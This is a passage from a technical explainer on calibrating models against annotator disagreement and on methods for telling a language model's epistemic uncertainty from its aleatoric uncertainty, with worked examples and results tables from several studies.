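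Baan and colleagues compared three classifiers on about 1,500 of these items. The first was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they had trained for this task. The second was the same model after *temperature scaling*, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The third was an "oracle" whose outputs are the observed vote shares. No classifier could match the 100 annotators' votes more closely, so a sensible measure of calibration to people should give the oracle a perfect score.

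They proposed three replacement measures, each of which compares the model's distribution $P$ with the vote shares $Q$ item by item:

- The entropy error is $H(P) - H(Q)$. It is positive when the model is less decided than the annotators and negative when it is more decided.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the options in the same order as the annotators do.
- The distribution error is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences:

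$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

In the 70/30 example, the model that gives A 99% has a perfect ranking score because it puts A first, but its distribution error is 0.29. A model that gives A 30% has an entropy error of zero, even though it puts B first. Of these three measures, only the distribution error is zero exactly when the two distributions match.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
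|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Mean distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. It is always "right", so an ECE of 0.25 means that the most popular label received about 75% of the votes on average. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE by almost four fifths but barely changed its distance from the annotators. It made both severe errors and near-exact matches with the votes rarer. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test items, so 0.03 is about the best ECE the method could achieve.

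They also asked how close a realistic classifier could come. For each item, they drew 20 of the 100 votes and measured how far the sample's vote shares were from those of the full vote. Two such samples had nearly identical patterns of error, with a KL divergence of 0.004 between them. RoBERTa's pattern of error diverged from a human sample's by 0.688, and still by 0.611 after temperature scaling. The human samples have a slight advantage because their 20 votes are among the 100, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

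ChaosNLI is an extreme case because Nie and colleagues selected items that people disagreed on. On a benchmark where nearly everyone agrees, the majority label and a random person's label are usually the same, so the two versions of ECE are about the same too.

### Is total variation distance a proper scoring rule?

Baan and colleagues state that their distribution error is a proper scoring rule. This holds when the complete distribution is known, because only a perfect match has zero distance. But a scoring rule has to work on outcomes, and an outcome may be a single vote. If one person chooses $y$, the vote share of $y$ is 1 and every other share is 0, so the distance becomes

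$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl[(1 - p(y)) + \sum_{k \neq y} p(k)\Bigr] = 1 - p(y)$$

This score is linear and isn't proper. With two options, it is identical to the absolute error from the urn example, under which a false report of 1.0 scored better than the honest 0.7.

More votes reduce the problem only gradually. With two options, the report that minimises the expected distance is the median of the vote share's distribution. For five votes and a true share of 0.7, this median is 0.8, so a model gets a smaller expected distance by reporting 0.8 (0.167) than by reporting the true share (0.173). With 100 votes, the best report is always within 0.01 of the true share, so the ChaosNLI results still hold. The Brier score does not have this bias, because the expected squared distance from the vote share is smallest at the true share for any number of votes.

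*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which teams predict how annotators' votes split. Earlier editions scored predictions with cross-entropy, which is proper even with a single vote. On some datasets, the 2025 edition used the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance and so has the same flaw.

*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out another weakness of such distances. A model that reports about 0.5 for everything does well on contested two-option items because the votes are also close to 0.5. The study's remedy is to include items on which people agree, and to check both whether the model ranks contested items above them and whether its probabilities match the votes.

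### How majority labels mislead temperature scaling

Developers use calibration data to correct models as well as to grade them, so a wrong target affects the probabilities that users see. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) against majority labels and against labels drawn at random from each item's label distribution, averaging the second score over 100 rounds.

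The simplest test by Tao and colleagues uses artificial data in three clusters. Annotators all agree on the label in the two outer clusters, but in the middle one 70% choose one label and 30% another. Tao and colleagues trained a small neural network on the majority labels, then fitted a temperature to majority labels too. This lowered the ECE against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the ECE against drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard correction methods gave almost the same result, and most of the remaining error was in the middle cluster.

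A single item shows why. With two options, the probability of A at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

where $z$ is the difference between the raw scores of A and B. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.90, so that $z = 2.20$. A temperature above 1 brings the probability closer to one half, and a temperature below 1 pushes it towards 1. If the stored label is always A, the log score $-\ln p_T$ keeps improving as $T$ falls, and nothing on this item stops the probability from approaching 1. If the target is the 70/30 split, the expected log score is $-0.7 \ln p_T - 0.3 \ln(1 - p_T)$, which is lowest at $p_T = 0.70$. That requires a temperature of about 2.6.

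A single temperature is applied to the whole dataset, so it is a compromise. Items where the model confidently contradicts the stored label raise the temperature, while contested items where it picks the majority label lower it. In the artificial test, the resulting temperature was 0.62, which would raise a probability of 0.90 to 0.97. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that majority labels always lead to a lower temperature than label distributions do when the model is more confident on contested items than the annotators are divided.

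This does not mean that temperature scaling with majority labels always makes calibration worse. The next table gives the ECE against drawn labels for one model on each of the four benchmarks. CIFAR-10H consists of small photographs with about 51 human labels each. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain images of skin lesions.

| Benchmark and model | No correction | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Temperature fitted to label distributions | Temperature fitted to one random label per item |
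|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87% | 18.72% | 9.76% | 10.09% |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.56% | 22.25% | 5.13% | 5.07% |

On all four benchmarks, fitting the temperature to majority labels gave a better result than no correction. These models were overconfident even about the majority label, so the fitted temperature was above 1, but it was still too low. On CIFAR-10H it was 2.03, compared with 3.18 when fitted to the label distributions.

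The choice of labels to fit to mattered more than the flexibility of the method. Tao and colleagues also tried a correction that adjusts every option separately and lets the options affect each other. When fitted to majority labels, it did worse than a single temperature in seven of eight combinations of benchmark and model. When fitted to label distributions, it reduced the ECE by 55% to 87% compared with a temperature fitted to majority labels.

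Moving some probability from the majority label to all the options equally can improve calibration even without any record of annotator disagreement. The amount moved depends on the model's average confidence. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) for RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI from 10.55% to 4.16%, but for another model on ISIC 2019 only from 17.04% to 15.49%. The method works only to the extent that the model's lack of confidence happens to resemble the annotators' disagreement.

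The two medical benchmarks provide weaker evidence because their annotators are simulated. Tao and colleagues generated the votes from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another, so a blurry picture of a mole has the same label distribution as a clear one.

### Why one random label per item is enough

A temperature can be estimated from single votes, as in the last column of the table, because it is one number for the whole dataset. Estimating it doesn't require knowing how people divide over each item, which a single vote reveals almost nothing about. As with the urn, the expected log score on one random label is the entropy of the item's label distribution plus the KL divergence of the model's distribution from it. The entropy doesn't depend on the temperature, so on average the temperature that gives the best log score on single random labels also brings the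 model closest to the full distributions. More votes per item reduce the random error in the estimate without changing which temperature is best on average.

The errors also cancel across items. If 1,000 items each split 70/30 in favor of A and we draw one random vote on each, about 700 of the votes will be for A, with a standard deviation of 14.5. That gives the overall share to within a few percentage points. Majority labeling would label all 1,000 items A, and adding more items would not correct the mistake. On CIFAR-10H, Tao and colleagues obtained a temperature of 3.174 on average with one random label and 3.180 with the full distributions.

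The label has to come from a randomly chosen annotator. If one person labels the entire dataset, the model becomes calibrated to that person.

Some purposes require more than one label per item. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) found in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* that even three to five annotations are too few for a model to learn how people disagree about a particular text. Their system estimates that disagreement by other means and abstains when the model's distribution is far from the estimate. The two findings are compatible because estimating one temperature requires much less information than estimating a separate distribution for every text.

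ECE against drawn labels has a similar limitation because it averages over items. Suppose 90% of people choose A on half of the items and 50% choose A on the other half. A model that reports 70% for A every time is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero, although it is off by 20 percentage points on every item. The Brier score does penalize this error. Its expected value is 0.21 for this model and 0.17 for one that reports the correct split on each item. For similar reasons, Baan and colleagues would drop ECE on such data and measure each item instead. Tao and colleagues keep it because a user typically sees one outcome per prediction, but they also report Brier and log scores. The example supports using at least one of those scores, since ECE alone cannot show whether a model's predictions distinguish contested items from the others.

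### Later experiments

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) reproduced the reversal in the 70/30 example with trained models. Kohli trained one version of a language model on ChaosNLI's majority labels and another on its vote shares. Their accuracies were similar, at 76.9% and 77.8%. The majority-label version had the lower ECE against majority labels (0.036 versus 0.098) but the higher ECE against the 100 votes (0.090 versus 0.031). The two kinds of ECE use somewhat different formulas, so each should be used only to compare the two models. The vote-share version was also better at identifying which items divide people, with a correlation of 0.64 between its entropy and the annotators' entropy, compared with 0.49 for the other version. It kept its lead when Kohli trained on 80 of the annotators and tested on the remaining 20.

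In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to label distributions, in nine combinations of model and dataset. The temperatures fitted to majority labels gave worse Brier scores in all nine. The average difference was 0.003 for CIFAR-10H photographs, on which people mostly agree, but 0.079 for ChaosNLI. A more flexible correction method showed the same pattern. The comparison somewhat favours the label distributions, because Dogah fitted their temperature by minimising the Brier score on half of the test items, then evaluated both temperatures by Brier score on the other half. The models were also small, and on one part of ChaosNLI they chose the majority label only 50% to 53% of the time.

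The most detailed test outside ChaosNLI is *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026), which used 9,553 Instagram comments. Five annotators labelled each comment as not cyberbullying or as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying, and at least three of them chose one of the severity levels. The study counted only the votes for those levels. All five annotators chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments. The study compared 11 systems by macro-F1, which measures agreement with the majority label and gives the rare severe comments as much weight as the common mild ones. The five best systems scored between 0.68 and 0.70.

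That narrow range hid large differences. Two versions of one model differed only in their training labels: one learned from majority labels and the other from label distributions. Their macro-F1 scores were 0.685 and 0.696 respectively, while their Brier scores against the annotators' votes were 0.294 and 0.155. Someone choosing between them by accuracy would have seen almost no reason to prefer either.

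Bisharat and colleagues then measured how much of this difference a correction after training could remove. For the version with a Brier score of 0.294, fitting a temperature to majority labels reduced the score to 0.182, and fitting a more flexible correction to the same labels reduced it to 0.164. Fitting the flexible correction to label distributions gave 0.144. Retraining on the distributions and then applying the correction gave 0.137. Even a perfect model could not get below about 0.069, because the few votes are only a small sample of opinion.

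Most of the gain therefore came from reducing overconfidence, for which majority labels were good enough. The label distributions added a smaller improvement of about 0.02, and on two other datasets, about irony and abusive language, the flexible correction fitted to them was no better than a simple temperature. This suggests that the extra benefit of using label distributions varies a good deal between tasks. It is consistent with the results of Tao and colleagues, whose real benchmarks also show a gain from majority labels.

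The study also confirms that one label per comment is enough to fit the correction, since the Brier score was 0.146 with either one label or five. Bisharat and colleagues add that measuring the fit requires the full distribution for every comment, which is true for measuring the absolute distance from the votes. But single random labels are enough to find out which of two models is closer if there are many comments, because the unknown spread of the votes adds the same amount to both expected Brier scores.

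Bisharat and colleagues tested whether a model's entropy could separate comments that divide annotators from those that don't. It scored 0.54, where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Correcting the model's probabilities improved the overall fit but barely changed this score.

### When a vote share is the wrong target

So far the 70% model has looked better than the 99% model, but that depends on the question. If 70% of people say Canberra is the capital of Australia and 30% say Sydney, the correct answer is still Canberra, and the disagreement is no reason for a model to be only 70% confident.

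Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, examined 39 datasets with both human labels and reference answers. They treated the share of votes for the winning label as the probability that it is correct. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 12%, and the shares usually understated how often the winning label was correct. This is to be expected if annotators make independent mistakes. When each of 100 annotators has a 70% chance of being right on a two-option question, the winning share will be around 70%, but the majority is almost certain to be right. Singer and colleagues prove that, as a crowd of independent annotators grows, its vote shares become calibrated to the truth only if annotators are almost always right.

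The proof assumes independent errors, but people often share a misconception, and then even a large majority can be wrong. Whether or not errors are independent, the vote share is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator gives a certain label, not the probability that the label is true. This makes it a good target for matters of interpretation or taste but not for facts.

Many items involve both facts and interpretation. People weave on a loom, so some of the 35 votes for "The woman is sewing" may come from annotators who confused weaving with sewing, and others from annotators who use "sewing" loosely. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to separate real disagreement from careless or dishonest labelling, although they consider ChaosNLI's quality checks strict. A model that matches the votes perfectly also reproduces the annotators' mistakes. The vote shares also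 depend on who votes, so the same model could score better or worse with a different group of annotators.

Finally, all these experiments use a fixed list of options, and most of them use classifiers that are much smaller than current chatbots. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) extends the approach to language models by asking them to estimate the probability that a person would give a text a certain label. It notes that such models are optimised to predict the majority label, especially when their training rewards answers that a program can verify. The task still has only two options. For free-text answers, somebody must first decide which responses count as the same. If one listener names the Beatles as the best musicians of all time and another names John Lennon, their votes could be counted together or separately, and that choice changes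 the "true" distribution.

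## Can a model's outputs show which kind of uncertainty it has?

*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, automates deciding which free-text answers count as the same. It has become a standard way to estimate a language model's uncertainty, alongside ensembles of models and probes of a model's internal states.

### How the three methods work

To calculate semantic entropy, researchers ask a model the same question many times. A second, smaller model compares the answers in pairs and groups two answers together if each implies the other. The entropy of the groups is the uncertainty estimate. Suppose researchers ask a model ten times what *kichwa* means, and it answers "head" four times, "it means head" three times and "tail" three times. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.09 nats. Grouping by meaning gives a 70/30 split and an entropy of 0.611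 nats.

An ensemble estimate uses the mutual information from the ensemble formula, which measures how far the members' predictions lie from their average. Training several large language models for this purpose would be very expensive. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) instead used three existing models from different companies: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. (B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.) They grouped all three models' answers by meaning to make the distributions comparable.

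A *probe* is a small model that predicts something from a larger model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Tomov and colleagues recorded these numbers at the last token of the question, then trained a linear formula and a small neural network to predict the KL divergence between the true answer distribution and the model's. Unlike the other two methods, a probe needs training questions for which the value it should predict is already known.

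Different uncertainty estimates often rate different questions as the most uncertain. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, compared semantic entropy with two alternatives on one benchmark. One estimates the number of distinct meanings from the similarities between answers, and the other asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True". For each method, they listed the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty. Their overlap figures imply that any two lists shared only 15% to 37% of their questions, while random lists would share about 10%.

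### Why variation signals ignorance when one answer is correct

If a question has exactly one correct answer, the true distribution has zero entropy, and the KL divergence is $-\ln p(y^*)$, where $p(y^*)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer $y^*$. Tomov and colleagues prove two bounds for this case.

High entropy always means a high KL divergence. With two possible answers, an entropy of at least 0.611 nats means that neither answer, including the correct one, has a probability above 0.7, so the KL divergence is at least $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$. With ten possible answers, the same entropy allows one of them a probability of up to 0.88, which lowers the minimum KL divergence to 0.12.

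Low entropy usually means a low KL divergence, provided the model is accurate on average. An entropy of at most 0.325 nats means that the top answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is correct, the KL divergence is at most 0.105. If it is wrong, the correct answer has at most 0.1, and the KL divergence is at least 2.303. A model with a low average can't make many such costly mistakes. For example, if the average is 0.2 and 80% of answers have low entropy, the share of low-entropy answers that are wrong is at most

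$$\frac{0.2}{2.303 \times 0.8} = 0.11$$

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, so when mutual information is high, that entropy is high too. The first bound then applies to the average prediction.

The guarantee for low entropy is of little use for judging any single answer, and of no use for a model that is often wrong. If the average is 2 nats instead of 0.2, the formula gives a limit above 100%. Chen and colleagues focus their criticism on this case, arguing that most popular methods measure only whether a model's answers are consistent, so a model that gives the same false answer every time looks certain. They recommend estimates that are trained or checked against correct answers.

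Their description of these methods as clustering fits semantic entropy well, because it sorts answers into clusters, but it fits the "True" method less well. Their evidence for the "True" method is a plot in which the internal states for high and low probabilities of "True" form separate groups. The model computes that probability from its internal states, so some separation is likely whether or not the process resembles clustering. The bounds also explain why consistency can be informative without access to the truth, because an accurate model can only rarely be consistently wrong.

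### Why the output distribution is not enough

Once a question may have several correct answers, these bounds no longer hold. Tomov and colleagues prove in a few lines that no other formula based on the output distribution alone can replace them. Let $P$ be a model's distribution over $K$ possible answers, and let $f(P)$ be any uncertainty score calculated from it. Now consider two possible truths:

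- The true distribution is exactly $P$. The KL divergence is zero.
- The only correct answer is the one that $P$ makes least likely. If its probability is $p_{\min}$, the KL divergence is $-\ln p_{\min}$. The smallest of $K$ probabilities can't be more than $1/K$, so this is at least $\ln K$.

The score $f(P)$ is the same in both cases because $P$ is the same. A model that reports 70% red and 30% blue is exactly right about the 70/30 urn. For an urn with only blue balls, the same report has a KL divergence of $-\ln 0.3 = 1.204$. Taking more samples from the model doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same 70/30 report.

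The proof does not rule out methods that also use the question. The wording of "Where in England was Judi Dench born?" suggests a single answer, while "Name one princess in *Frozen*" allows several. Tomov and colleagues point out that the difficulty comes from not knowing how much the correct answers vary, rather than the variation itself. If all $K$ answers are known to be equally likely, the KL divergence can be calculated directly from $P$, and low entropy is a sign of error.

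The proof is also for the worst case, in which the truth can be anything. Entropy could still be a useful clue on the questions people actually ask, but that has to be tested.

Ensembles do not solve this problem. The truth could equal the members' average however much they disagree, and Young's results show that members can also agree while all of them lack the same knowledge.

### Tests on questions with several correct answers

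Tomov and colleagues built two datasets with reference distributions. MAQA\* has 468 questions, most of which have several correct answers, and AmbigQA\* has 2,553 questions, many of which can be read in more than one way. A language model reworded each question to ask for exactly one answer. The team then searched about 65 million English Wikipedia passages for each correct answer alongside a keyword from the question, and another model checked whether each passage found stated the fact.

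An answer's reference probability is its share of the confirmed passages. The three components of the "fire triangle", heat, fuel and oxygen, had 31, 32 and 25 confirmed passages, so their reference probabilities are about 35%, 36% and 28%.

The study scored each method by *concordance*, the fraction of question pairs in which the method assigns more uncertainty to the question with the higher KL divergence. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B, except for the ensemble, which combines all three models. TriviaQA is a quiz benchmark with one correct answer per question.

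| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the single likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Across the study's six models, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, between 0.52 and 0.59 on MAQA\*, and between 0.57 and 0.67 on AmbigQA\*. The linear probe's scores fell less, but they were not very high to begin with. On the questions with the most evenly spread reference distributions, many methods did worse than guessing, and more varied answers tended to be closer to the reference.

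Larger models did not solve the problem. From the 1B to the 27B version of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any correct answer and give many different wrong ones, so the variation does reflect ignorance, while larger models' answers more often vary among correct ones. The 27B model is still small by current standards, so the trend may not continue.

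### Is Wikipedia a good reference?

Wikipedia passages support Elsa as a princess in *Frozen* 188 times and Anna 91 times, which gives reference probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. A model that always names Elsa is always right, but its KL divergence from the reference is infinite because it gives Anna a probability of zero. Tomov and colleagues avoid infinities by giving missing answers a probability of 0.01, which reduces the divergence here to about 0.9.

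Suppose a model names Olaf, the snowman, half of the time and otherwise names Elsa and Anna in the reference proportions. It gives each correct answer half its reference probability, so its KL divergence is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. By this measure, the model scores as more knowledgeable than one that is never wrong, even though half of its answers are wrong.

The Elsa case is also common in practice. Tomov and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions, such as chatbots, gave the same answer every time to most questions, even when several answers were correct. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases. If the repeated answer is correct, the benchmark still counts the low estimate as a mistake, even though a user who wanted only one answer got a correct one.

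Tomov and colleagues defend the reference by arguing that an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution of its training text. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach the distribution of factual mentions in this way. When they repeated the counts with two other large text collections, the distributions and scores were similar. This shows that the counts are fairly stable, but not that a good answer should follow them.

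Their calculation of the model's own distribution may also distort the results. They draw answers at random, then weight each one by its probability. This counts probability twice, because likely answers are both drawn more often and weighted more heavily. With many samples, they would record a model's 70/30 split between two wordings as 84/16, unless they removed repeated answers before weighting.

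These problems make the size of the fall in the table hard to interpret, but they don't affect the proof. Semantic entropy is also still unreliable if the aim is simply to avoid wrong answers. A model that names Elsa and Anna equally often has an entropy of 0.693 nats and is never wrong, while one that names Elsa and Olaf equally often has the same entropy and is wrong half the time.

### Comparing a model with a larger one

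A larger model can provide extra information about which kind of uncertainty a smaller one has. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of text that begins "Vänern is the largest lake in". A small model may be unsure of the next word, but a larger one will be confident that it is "Sweden". After "Vänern is", both are unsure because many continuations are natural. The paper therefore calls a small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model is confident, and roughly aleatoric if the larger model is also unsure.

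Researchers trained a linear probe on the internal states of LLaMA 7B to predict whether LLaMA 65B would be confident. To make the test hard, they chose tokens on which the small model was about equally unsure. They treated its uncertainty as epistemic where the large model was confident and as aleatoric where the large model was also unsure. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random epistemic case above a random aleatoric one. On new Wikipedia articles, the probe scored 0.93 and the small model's entropy scored 0.54. The same probe scored 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer forums.

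The larger model is needed only to label the training data. After that, the probe works with the small model alone. But the high scores come from a simplified test that left out cases where the larger model was moderately uncertain. Including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 75%. The labeling also counts gaps in the larger model's knowledge as aleatoric uncertainty, and a developer has no larger model to label data for its largest one.

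These results do not contradict the probes' poor scores in the *Frozen* study. Ahdritz and colleagues predicted whether another model would be sure of the next token, while Tomov and colleagues predicted the distance from Wikipedia's answer frequencies. Internal states may contain more information about the first than about the second.

### Giving the model a hint

The *in-context learning test*, also by Ahdritz and colleagues, needs no second model. It completes a copy of the text with one of the model's own guesses, then puts that copy before the original text, with a marker between them that normally separates documents. The idea is that a model that lacks a fact will copy the guess, while a model that has learned that many continuations are possible will still spread its probability among them. The test tries several guesses and records the lowest entropy that results.

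This worked to some extent with LLaMA 7B, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's original entropy. With LLaMA 30B it scored 0.61. It failed with Pythia, another family of models, where its score of 0.53 or 0.54 was no better than that of the original entropy. Leaving out the separator reduced LLaMA 7B's score to 0.56, so the method depends on details of the prompt.

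*Iterative prompting*, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a similar idea to whole answers. The prompt says that a certain answer is possible and then asks the question again. A large change in the model's answer distribution counts as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The method was designed for questions with several correct answers, but when Tomov and colleagues tested it on Gemma 3 12B, it scored 0.90 on TriviaQA, 0.60 on MAQA\* and 0.66 on AmbigQA\*. It beat semantic entropy only on MAQA\*, and only slightly. Tomov and colleagues object that language models often follow misleading information in a prompt even when they could answer correctly without it. A model that does this will appear to have epistemic uncertainty in either test, even if it has little.

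### Clarifying the question

If a question is ambiguous, one can vary the question instead of the model. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write several clarifications of a question and then collect answers to each clarified version. They apply the ensemble formula with clarifications in place of models and the two labels swapped, so the mutual information becomes the aleatoric term and the average entropy becomes the epistemic term. Unlike disagreement between models, which suggests that some of them lack knowledge, disagreement between clarifications suggests that the question was unclear. Suppose "Who is the president of this country?" could refer to two countries. If a model always gives one name for the first country and a different name for the second, it has 0.693 nats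 of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric. If it splits its answers equally between the two names for both countries, the total is the same, but all of it is epistemic.

Hou and colleagues tested whether the aleatoric term could identify ambiguous questions in a sample of 200 from the original AmbigQA. When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the questions and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, the term had an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. Its AUROC rose to 0.898 with the dataset's human-written clarifications. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in noticing what is unclear, which can require looking up the subject.

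Clarifying the question "Name one component of the fire triangle" would not reduce the spread of answers, because the question is already clear. The method would therefore count that spread as epistemic, and it would do the same with a coin toss. Hou and colleagues state that their epistemic term is valid only if ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* treats the randomness of sampling as a third source of uncertainty, separate from ambiguous input and gaps in knowledge.

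### Comparing models of similar size

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) look for confident mistakes by comparing models from different companies. They measure how similar a model's answers are to each other and subtract their similarity to other models' answers. The difference is large if a model always gives one answer and the others always give unrelated ones, even though the model looks certain on its own.

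The study used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including factual questions, translation and summaries. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation, the models disagreed clearly more on wrong answers than on correct ones. Adding this disagreement to a model's own variation detected errors better than the variation alone, with the same total number of samples. The study found a similar benefit with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SimpleQA.

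The method requires access to several comparably good models but not to their probabilities or internal states. It was most informative on tasks with a unique correct answer. If one model answers "Elsa" and another answers "Anna", they disagree although neither is wrong. This is consistent with the ensemble's score of 0.51 on MAQA\*. The models can also agree on a wrong answer if they all share a misconception.

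A newer method needs only one model. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty by how strongly small changes to a model's parameters would change the probability of its output. The researchers combined this with two measures of aleatoric uncertainty and tracked all three as models worked through a problem. The combination predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of up to 0.807, but the epistemic measure alone did slightly worse than the aleatoric ones. The method requires full access to the model's parameters. Both test sets consist of mathematics or logic problems with one correct answer, so the results don't show whether the method can separate ignorance from real variation.

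### Learning from pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, offer the strongest theoretical solution, but it requires training data with two independent answers to each question, for example from two experts. The model learns to predict the first answer, then to predict the second after seeing the first. Seeing the first answer helps it predict the second only if it hasn't already learned the true distribution of answers.

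Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5 because it knows that every coin is fair. After seeing one toss land heads, it still predicts 0.5 for the next toss of the same coin. Another model faces a mixture of coins, half of which always land heads and half always tails, and can't tell them apart. It also starts at 0.5, but after seeing heads it predicts heads with certainty. Johnson and colleagues turn the difference into an estimate of the squared error in the probability of an answer $y$:

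$$V(y) = p(y)\,\bigl[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\bigr]$$

Here $p(y \mid y)$ is the probability that the second answer is $y$ after the first was $y$. For the fair coins, $V = 0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = 0$. For the mixture, $V = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$. This is correct because the true probability of heads is always 0 or 1, and the squared distance from 0.5 is 0.25. Johnson and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average whenever the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated. The earlier impossibility proof does not apply to this method because the distribution of pairs contains information that the distribution of single answers lacks.

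They tested it on the CIFAR-10H photographs, training with labels from two randomly chosen annotators per image. They also made a harder version with extra categories and scrambled pixels. The table compares each method's average estimate of its squared error with the actual error.

| Method | Estimate | Actual error | Estimate, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
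| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, best version | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate did not change when its actual error almost tripled, while pair prediction followed the error closely.

For text, Johnson and colleagues measure confidence with the ratio $p(y)/p(y \mid y)$, which is the probability a model gives an answer divided by the probability it gives the same answer once that answer is in its input. Suppose we ask a model about a digit of π, and people who know that the digit is even say "it's an even number" 20% of the time. If the model is certain the digit is even, it gives this sentence a probability of 0.2 both times, so the ratio is 1. If it assigns even and odd equal probability, it gives the sentence 0.1 at first and 0.2 the second time, so the ratio is 0.5. When the model's predictions are calibrated, the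 chance that the statement is false is at most one minus the ratio, which is 50% in the second case. The sentence's low probability alone would not give this limit, because it is partly due to the many other true things people could say.

In an experiment with such statements, filtering by this ratio let through more answers than filtering by grouping samples by meaning, at a similar or lower error rate. But the model had only 19 million parameters, and its predictions of pairs were not perfectly calibrated. The ratio should never exceed 1, but it reached about 10,000 for some malformed sentences. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would work for a general-purpose chatbot, and ordinary training text seldom includes two independent answers to the same question.

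Pairs can also be used to evaluate a model that was trained in the usual way. For a yes-or-no question with true probability $q$, let $p$ be the model's probability and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two independent outcomes, each 1 or 0. Then the average value of

$$(y_1 - p)(y_2 - p)$$

is $(q - p)^2$, the avoidable part of the Brier score. For the 70/30 urn and a report of 0.9, the product is 0.01 after two red balls, −0.09 after one of each colour and 0.81 after two blue balls. These results have probabilities of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, so the average is 0.04, the same avoidable penalty as before. A single pair says very little, but the average over many questions shows how much of a model's error more knowledge could remove, without anyone knowing $q$ for any question. Two annotators can label the same photograph independently, but tomorrow's weather will happen only once.

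## How should a question with several correct answers be scored?

Some questions have several correct answers because their wording is ambiguous, and others because their subject allows more than one. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a question ambiguous if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. By this definition, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia. "Where is the Colosseum?" is unambiguous, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct, and so is "How should I organise my desk?", because different pieces of good advice are compatible.

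A model asked the Georgia question can say which answer is for the country and which is for the US state, or ask which one the user means. "What are the renewable energy sources?", an example from *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), is already clear, so asking doesn't help and the right response is a list.

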